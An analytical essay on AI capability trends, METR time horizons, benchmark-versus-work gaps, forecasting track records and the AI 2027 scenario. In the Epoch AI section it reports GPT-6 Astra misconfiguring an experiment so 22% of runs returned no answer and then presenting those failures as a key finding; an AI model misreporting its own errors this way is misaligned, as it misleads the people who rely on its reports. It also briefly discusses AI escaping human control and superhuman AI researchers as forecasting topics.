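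The ECI estimates a horizon only indirectly. Since 5 points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, a small error in the index becomes a large one in hours. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the model an overall score of 166, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the software score is a better match. Using it would shorten the estimated horizon by about a quarter and reduce the ratio from 33 to 25.

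The conversion to 80% matters more. If Naam used the same internal figure of 12 minutes throughout, his ratio of 33 implies an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours on METR's tasks. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November. Dividing 27 hours by 4, at the low end of what METR found for early models, gives a similar 80% horizon of 6.8 hours. But dividing by 14, as for Claude Opus 4.6, gives about 2 hours, which is about 10 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ECI objection could therefore remove much of the gap, but not all of it.

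The objection about Anthropic cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's real results with the expected results of its own models. It applies better to the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the frontier as a whole, but Anthropic's public lead in software was small. Lee puts Claude Fable 5.1 three points above GPT-6 Astra, which is equivalent to a time horizon about 1.5 times as long. An unreleased Anthropic model could be much further ahead. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would settle the matter.

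Impossible tasks have a surprisingly large effect. A researcher may ask an agent for something that no one could do, for example because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of all tasks were like this, a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, and any real agent would have no 80% horizon at all. Suppose the share is the same for short and long tasks. Removing the impossible ones from OpenAI's October data changes the horizons as follows:

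| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 8.2 hours | 4.5 hours |

Even if half of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon stays below the 6.6 hours that Naam's ratio implies. If 10% or 20% are impossible, which is more plausible, the ratio would shrink by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7.

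Measuring the gap in minutes may also exaggerate it. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If real research tasks behave similarly, an agent with a 12-minute horizon is almost as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon. Measured from 30 minutes instead of 12, Naam's 33-fold gap would be 13-fold.

Other choices in the OpenAI data may inflate the agents' success rate. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and in September OpenAI said that it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include the vague work at which models are weakest. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Including those tasks would more than double the success rate compared with counting only unaided successes,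 but models get no such help in METR's tests.

Several of these corrections could apply at once and might together shrink the gap to a factor of a few. None makes it likely that models do as well at real research as on METR's tasks.

### Work that people have to judge

METR and Epoch AI have tested models on work that only people can grade. METR's November update included several tasks that call for judgement and bear on automating AI research. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, according to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who in 2024 had thought it premature to write off scaling, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

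Like a benchmark score near 0%, a count of zero useful designs can't show whether models are improving. Models could be improving quickly at designing evaluations without yet producing one that METR would use.

Epoch AI's test covers tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders mark each result against the rubric they would use for a colleague, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised all of those results.

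While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's style, put so much information into a graphic that it was hard to read.

In November, Hong reported results for six models, including two newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although their ECI scores are roughly equal. That gap is a reason not to use the ECI to predict performance in a particular job.

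The complete failure is partly due to how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks models have mastered will always make the models look far from useful.

A pass mark of 100% also hides progress until late. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each of them independently with the same probability:

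| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 65% to 82% barely changes how much work an employer can hand over, but a further rise to 95% changes it greatly. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows how usefulness could lag for years and then catch up quickly. Hong and colleagues expect economic impact to grow this way as AI passes the threshold for more tasks.

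### Is the gap constant or widening?

A gap in level and a gap in growth have very different consequences for a forecast. Let $G_0$ be today's ratio between the horizon on tests and the horizon at work, and let $d_T$ and $d_W$ be their doubling times. After a time $t$ the ratio is

$$G(t) = G_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/d_T - t/d_W}$$

If the doubling times are equal, the ratio stays at $G_0$, and the work horizon reaches every milestone $d_T \log_2 G_0$ later than the test horizon does. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months. If the work horizon grows more slowly, the delay gets longer with every milestone, and the trend on tests is no longer a useful guide to real work.

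The next table shows how long each of Naam's implied 80% horizons would take to grow to a working month of 167 hours. The last two doubling times come from OpenAI's data.

| 80% horizon today | Doubling time | Wait for a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours, on tests | 3.6 months | 1.4 years |
| 12 minutes, at work | 3.6 months | 2.9 years |
| 12 minutes, at work | 5 months | 4 years |
| 12 minutes, at work | 19 months | 15 years |

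Naam says the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. If he is right, the gap is a much bigger problem for forecasters than its present size suggests.

OpenAI's figures for March and October give a less clear answer. They support a wide range of growth rates, depending on whether one fits a separate steepness for each month or assumes that it stayed the same:

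| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate steepness | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate steepness | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, shared steepness | 37 min | 150 min | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, shared steepness | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

When the curves shared one steepness, horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, and the gap did not widen. When each curve had its own steepness, the 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This made the curve flatter, and extending a flatter curve down to easy tasks puts its 80% point at a shorter task length.

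The 80% horizon is also far outside the two bands, so small changes in the data change it a lot. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. At 37% it would have been under 10 minutes, lower than in March, even though the agents would have done better. The two bands therefore can't establish that the 80% horizon grew slowly. Success rates for shorter tasks would constrain the curve, and OpenAI does track several bands.

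Better choices about what to delegate could also account for some of the improvement, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring runs, the task agents do best. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and the agents' success rates stayed at 79% and 25%, respectively. If the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 40%, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But researchers were also delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would hide some real improvement.

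Use inside the companies also seems to be growing rapidly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost a little over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. Heavy use does not prove good results, though, and interviewees still complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop".

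Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and growth from near zero will look fast when expressed as a multiple. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's usefulness stayed flat while test scores rose.

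Several organisations, using different methods, have found evidence of a gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work. There is much less evidence that the two improve at different rates. Naam's claim covers one company over four months, a period in which METR's trend implies only about one doubling. His Google comparison and METR's judgement tasks each give a result for a single date, so neither measures growth.

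Epoch AI has published two rounds of its test, three weeks apart. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, so even the direction of the gap depends on which company's models you follow.

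## How have forecasts that a trend would end or continue turned out?

Every exponential trend ends eventually, but it is hard to judge when. In older fields, some forecasters kept predicting a levelling-off that did not come, while others planned for continued growth just before it ended. In AI, most of the forecasts that have missed since early 2025 were too low.

### Solar panels and birth rates

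The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes a pattern in its central scenario for solar power. Each edition kept yearly installations flat at the latest figure. Installations then rose, and the next edition kept them flat at the higher figure.

Total capacity grows linearly if yearly installations stay flat. If installations grow by 25% a year, a flat projection understates them by a factor of 3 after five years and 9 after ten.

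In the 2018 edition's baseline, yearly additions fell to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2021, the research firm BloombergNEF expected 160 to 209 gigawatts to be added that year. BloombergNEF's 2019 forecast for 2021 had also been too low, at 124 to 157 gigawatts, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

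A journal review of every IEA Outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those of solar growth were much too low. According to a critic in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth?* (2020), the agency defends itself by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. Ge and colleagues defended their S-curve for METR's time horizons in much the same way.

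Birth rates are a similar case. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander shows a series of United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. In each projection the fall soon slows, while the real rate keeps dropping. The UN built some of this slowdown into its method. In its 2008 revision, it assumed that every country would eventually converge on 1.85 children per woman, so projected rates below that level had to rise. A birth rate can't go below zero, so the fall must slow at some point. Alexander thinks this may have happened in South Korea in 2025, but not yet in Colombia or Chile.

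### Aircraft and processors

The official airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Alexander explains this by the limits of the last type of engine and the lack of money or political will to develop a better one. The second reason matters more, because faster flight was already physically possible. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, flew at twice the record speed in 1967, though it doesn't count for the record because a larger aircraft carried it into the air.

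Processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, stopped for a physical reason. The heat from each unit of a chip's area depends on the number of transistors there $N$, their capacitance $C$, the voltage $V$ and the clock speed $f$:

$$\text{heat} \propto N C V^2 f$$

Each generation of chips shrank the length of transistors by a factor of about 1.4. That doubled $N$ and cut $C$ by a factor of 1.4. Engineers also lowered the voltage by a factor of 1.4, which halved $V^2$, so they could raise the clock speed by a factor of 1.4 without making the chip any hotter. But transistors leak current at very low voltages, so in the early 2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further. Without that reduction, the same changes double the heat.

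Intel's fastest desktop chips reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 5,000 times the clock speed of its first microprocessor in 1971. Over the next two decades, the top clock speed less than doubled.

Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that if the existing trend continued, chips would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor by 2005. Intel still announced a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, which it had to cancel in October 2004.

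Forecasters could identify the limit on clock speeds and estimate when the trend would reach it. Neither the IEA nor the UN had a comparable estimate. Solar power supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity in 2018, and its price kept falling as factories made more panels, so nothing required installations to stop growing that year.

A forecast that correctly names a limit can still be wrong about a plateau, because people may find a way around the limit. When clock speeds stalled, chipmakers put several processor cores on each chip, and computing power kept growing. Someone who measured progress in computing by clock speed alone would have announced a plateau far too early. People who inferred the end of AI progress from the pre-training stall of 2024 made the same mistake.

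### Lindy's law

Alexander recommends applying Lindy's law to a trend that nobody understands, which means expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The rule follows from the assumption that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its lifetime.

Let $L$ be the trend's total lifetime and $T$ its age today. If the moment is random, the fraction $T/L$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least $t$ more years only if $L$ is at least $T + t$, which means that $T/L$ is at most $T/(T+t)$. The chance of that is $T/(T+t)$, so

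$$P(\text{ends within } t) = 1 - \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The chance is one half when $t = T$, so the median remaining life equals the age. The mean of this distribution is infinite, although Alexander also calls the median the average.

Alexander applies the formula to a geyser. If it last erupted 10 minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in a billion.

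Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The rule then gives a 22% chance ($1 - 7/9$) that the trend ends within two years. But its 95% range for the remaining life is very wide, from 1/39 of the trend's current age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year trend, that is 66 days to 273 years.

The result also depends on when the trend started. Progress sped up in 2024, and a trend that began then was two years old, which gives a 50% chance that it ends within another two years. Both figures can be right because they refer to different events. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the fast trend of 2024 would be over, but the exponential growth since 2019 would continue.

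A worse problem is that nobody came across this trend at random. METR published its chart in March 2025 because the horizons already formed a straight line over six years. If a trend attracts attention only after $m$ years, the observer arrives at a random moment in what is left, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{ends within } t) = 1 - \frac{T-m}{(T-m)+t}$$

With $T = 7$ and $m = 6$, the chance that it ends within two years is 67%.

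| Clock starts with | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First model on METR's chart, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster progress, 2024 | 2 | 50% |
| Publication of METR's chart, 2025 | 1 | 67% |

The last figure is probably too high, since six years of growth before anyone charted it is some evidence that the trend is durable. But 22% is too low for anyone who chose the trend because it had lasted.

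Lindy's law would have given a better forecast than the IEA's for solar power, but it would have failed for clock speeds. In 2001 clock speeds had been rising for 30 years, so the rule gave only a 9% chance that they would stop rising within three years. Gelsinger's calculation about heat was a much better guide. Alexander would agree, since he offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance. Forecasters aren't quite that ignorant about AI, because they know a good deal about the growth of chips, power and spending, even if they can't predict new training methods.

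### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the groups as follows:

- Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, and the general public were too low by the most.
- AI experts did better but were still too low.
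- Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took between six and 18.

Many of the forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up to collect precise predictions every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table gives the main forecasts and results.

| Question | Forecast | Forecaster | Result |
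|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | Todd | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

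Todd had been more bullish than most people on the two benchmarks, so the typical forecasts were even further off.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. The experts on the panel were less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee such progress, in a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

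Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also treated small gains on hard benchmarks as small improvements, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large in log-odds as one from 10% to 20% (0.71 and 0.81, respectively).

The method has a bias that Todd doesn't discuss. Most of the forecasts are for the end of 2026, but Todd scored them in October, when a forecast could already be proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's own median for the revenue of frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out to be too high. Anthropic's optimistic forecast can't be proved too high yet either. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines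 by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Progress in mathematics has roughly matched this forecast, but in November no public model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

Todd also scores the forecasts informally, mostly by comparing central estimates with results, and doesn't calculate a score that rewards forecasters for giving the right probabilities. Some of the numbers from Todd's 2025 article were never meant as formal forecasts.

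### Forecasters who were nearly right

Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines an earlier survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
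|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On benchmarks, these forecasters were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and two of their five forecasts were almost exact. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, while Todd, months later, predicted only 32% for the end of 2026. People who followed AI closely and expected rapid progress therefore forecast 2025 well, which weakens Todd's claim that almost everyone's forecasts were too low.

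The forecasters did much worse on revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure from August 2024 instead of the correct end-of-year figure, which was about $6.4 billion. The old figure explains only part of their error, because many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters do not always underestimate technological progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. They had underestimated progress in AI, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they had overestimated progress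 in climate technology. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from a general habit of caution.

### The pessimism of late 2025

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 at 15%, down from 25% at the beginning of the year. He lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring a time horizon of eight hours by the time GPT-5 was released, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Greenblatt suspected that the faster progress of 2025 was a single jump at o3, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

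Greenblatt also estimated that the earlier date would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would mean horizons doubling every 96 days. Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance. In November 2026, METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 110 days, which is much closer to 96 than to 170. The forecasts for 2029 and 2033 can't be judged yet, but the argument for moving them later now looks weaker.

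Many others also moved their forecasts later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a strong form of general AI went from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) attributes the change to a few widely shared arguments. One was that reasoning models had improved at mathematics and code without getting much better at tasks such as booking a flight. The others came from Toby Ord and concerned the limits on thinking time and the inefficiency of reinforcement learning.

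The pessimism was out of date before Wiblin published that explanation. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, he compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that all the supposed obstacles remained. For example, models still could not learn on the job as people do. Instead, more training had made them reliable enough to finish long tasks. Wiblin also came to think that longer thinking time had contributed less to earlier gains than people believed, so one of the main arguments for a slowdown rested partly on an overestimate.

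### Forecasts of METR's time horizon for 2026

In late 2025, soon after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee informally polled colleagues on the longest 50% time horizon they would measure by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average probability of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. A commenter objected that this was far above the trend.

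Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026).

After Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour time horizon, solving 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. One reason was that people can usually divide a month-long project into smaller pieces, so an AI that can do each piece and keep good records might finish projects of almost any size.

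In November, after switching to new and harder tasks, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That agrees well with the staff poll and Cotra's first forecast, and is far below the revised one. But if horizons doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, as METR's measured growth rate implies, they would reach about 96 hours by the end of December, close to the revised forecast.

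So the horizon in minutes supports the January forecast, while its growth rate supports the revision. Nobody can say which forecast was better without results for all the models on one set of tasks. Cotra had doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure AI's true horizon through 2026, and METR's staff, when polled, also thought there was a substantial chance that they would have no comparable figure to report.

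### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. It is unusually easy to check because it gives dates and numbers. Its authors grade it by comparing how fast each quantity changed with the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

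The first grading, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The individual results varied widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | Corrected curve | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
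| 80% time horizon | Curve originally published | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last two rows differ because the published graph contained an error. Time horizons were well behind the graph's forecast but slightly ahead of the corrected model's.

With more data, the overall figure rose to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Sixteen months after the story was published, events were therefore about two to five months behind it. That is impressive for such an extreme scenario, although the authors were grading their own work. They had also presented the story as a single likely path, and themselves expected the real events to come later.

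Their own forecasts changed more than the scenario's score. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. By April 2026 it had moved to mid-2028, partly because he and his coauthors now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August it was November 2027.

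After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. In February they had judged AI's help with research to be behind the scenario. So large a change in nine months may reflect a real change in AI, but it also shows how hard the speed-up is to measure. The 1.7 figure depends on METR's uncertain guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

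### Many forecasts of one period

The forecasts in this record are far from independent. They cover the same 18 months, the same few companies and mostly the same kinds of task. If $n$ forecasts have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, their average is only as informative as that of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between forecasts, 20 of them give as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and 1,000 give as much as 2.0. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably high. If Todd is right, many of the misses came from the same doubt about whether the fast trend of 2024 would last. The IEA's solar projections, which were too low for years, are also closer to one error repeated every year than to many separate errors.

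Counting successes also favours people who predict continuation. Someone who predicted every year from 1972 that clock speeds would keep rising would have been right for three decades and then badly wrong. That record looks much better than that of someone who predicted a stop every year and was right only at the end, but it wouldn't have helped anyone tell when the trend would end. Similarly, AI critics have been predicting a plateau since 2022, and their failed predictions don't rule out a later one.

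Past forecasts still suggest that trends in AI capability are more likely to continue than to end over the next year or so. Forecasters who extended the recent pace generally did better than those who expected it to fade, and Todd's forecasts improved after they were based on the faster trend. The record is much less useful for forecasting several years ahead, because it contains no period in which a major input to AI ran short.

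Forecasters whose numbers were too low in 2026 may overcorrect if they raise all of them. The pessimists of late 2025 gave great weight to a few disappointing months, and many reversed their view after a few good ones. If progress slows in 2027, the forecasts that assume the faster trend will all be too high.

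## How are the same trends used to argue for optimism and for caution?

To draw advice from a trend in AI capability, people have to assume what level of capability matters, when the trend will reach it, and what will happen then. People who agree about the trend often disagree about these assumptions, so they can use the same chart to argue for pausing AI development or for speeding it up.

### From a curve to advice

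Once someone has chosen a threshold, the forecast date follows from today's time horizon and its doubling time. The threshold is usually a judgement. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues were forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that this would take an 80% time horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year. Assuming plain exponential growth at the four-month doubling time the team then expected, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

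"Caution" has two meanings in these arguments. Caution about AI's dangers usually depends on the trend continuing, since a model that never gets much better is unlikely to escape human control. Caution about forecasting means doubting that it will continue. The two can conflict, as when a sceptic dismisses a warning because the chart behind it looks unreliable. But someone can hold both, because being very unsure when powerful AI will arrive means not ruling out that it will arrive soon.

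### A projection to 2030

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, use METR's time horizons to argue for economic reform. They think that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to harm people and the environment. Their projection has five steps:

1. Take METR's 80% time horizons for 32 models, from February 2019 to November 2025.
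2. Keep the 10 models with "gpt" in their names.
3. Divide each horizon by GPT-4's.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms, which gives a doubling time of about seven months.
5. Extend the line to the end of 2030.

They conclude that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

"200 times more capable" here refers only to the length of the time horizon. METR originally gave GPT-5 an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, and 200 times that is 83 hours, or about two working weeks. An AI that reliably finished two-week software projects would be very valuable, but the phrase suggests something much stranger. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same gain is about 38 points, at 5 points per doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 was already 24 points above GPT-5 in November 2026.

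Choosing models by name is odd because it excludes every other company's models, as well as OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Half of the remaining ten are versions of GPT-4 from March 2023 to May 2024, when progress was slow. But the choice has little effect on the estimated growth rate, because the fit to all 32 models gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8.

Kwa and colleagues found that using 80% instead of 50% success also makes little difference to the growth rate, but the choice matters for any threshold in hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, and 200 times that is 457 hours. If the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, the projection exceeds it at 50% success but reaches only half of it at 80%.

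The length of the projection matters most. The line covers almost seven years of data and extends five years beyond it, so a small error in the doubling time leads to a large error in the projected horizon. The table shows how many times longer the horizon would become, starting from GPT-5's release.

| Doubling time | Source | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 months | Upper end of the interval, 32 models | 109 | 317 |
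| 7 months | Fit to 10 GPT models | 187 | 611 |
| 6.0 months | Lower end of the interval, 32 models | 448 | 1,780 |
| 4.3 months | METR, models from 2023 onwards | 5,000 | 34,000 |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 26,000 | 260,000 |

The published figure of 200 fits the start of 2030 much better than the end. Either "by 2030" means the start of the year, or the fitted line runs well below GPT-5. The 95% interval for the doubling time alone gives a four-fold range at the start of 2030, but O'Neill and colleagues state their multiples without a range. They warn that people underestimate exponential growth, yet they project far slower growth than the recent trend. Their projection could also be far too high if progress stalls in 2028.

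They support the projection with a chart of 12 AI measures, most of which double in less than two years, the doubling time that Moore's law gives for the number of transistors on a chip. But they first discarded every measure that an exponential fitted badly, which left 158 out of 298, and chose the 12 from those. That filter would probably have removed any measure that had stalled, so the chart can't show that exponential growth is typical of AI.

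The weakest step in the argument is from the projection to the advice. O'Neill and colleagues recommend caps on resource use, a job guarantee, not-for-profit AI companies, and AI designed as a tool rather than an independent agent. They never say which of these would be necessary at 200 times GPT-5 but not at 20 times. Most of the proposals were already common in writing on "degrowth", which rejects economic growth as a goal. The reasons for them come from that view of the economy, and the trend only adds urgency. Someone who thinks markets handle new technology well could accept the whole projection and recommend the opposite.

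### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The most prominent warning comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

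They reached the 2027 date by several methods. A straight line through recent gains in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and Anthropic's record of how much of its work AI has automated gives late 2027. Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate or on companies' own figures, and errors in those would shift most of the dates together.

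These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such an AI safe. If people followed this advice and the AI didn't arrive in 2027, the delay wouldn't show whether the forecast had been right.

Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in the autumn, and in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons included METR's report and OpenAI's figures showing that, among the tenth of its researchers who used AI most, agent use rose from about $1,000 a day to over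 $7,000 during the summer.

Patel points to progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that AI still shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this weakness matters less for AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe works and don't need a theory of why.

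Critics doubt that AI research is as easy to check as a proof. One wrote to Patel that improving a score is easier than defining one worth improving. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as pre-training loss or how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Loss is a poor example, because it barely reflected the gains that put o3 so far ahead of GPT-4o. The video game is a better example, but a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training recipe requires training a model, so AI research may not speed up as mathematics did.

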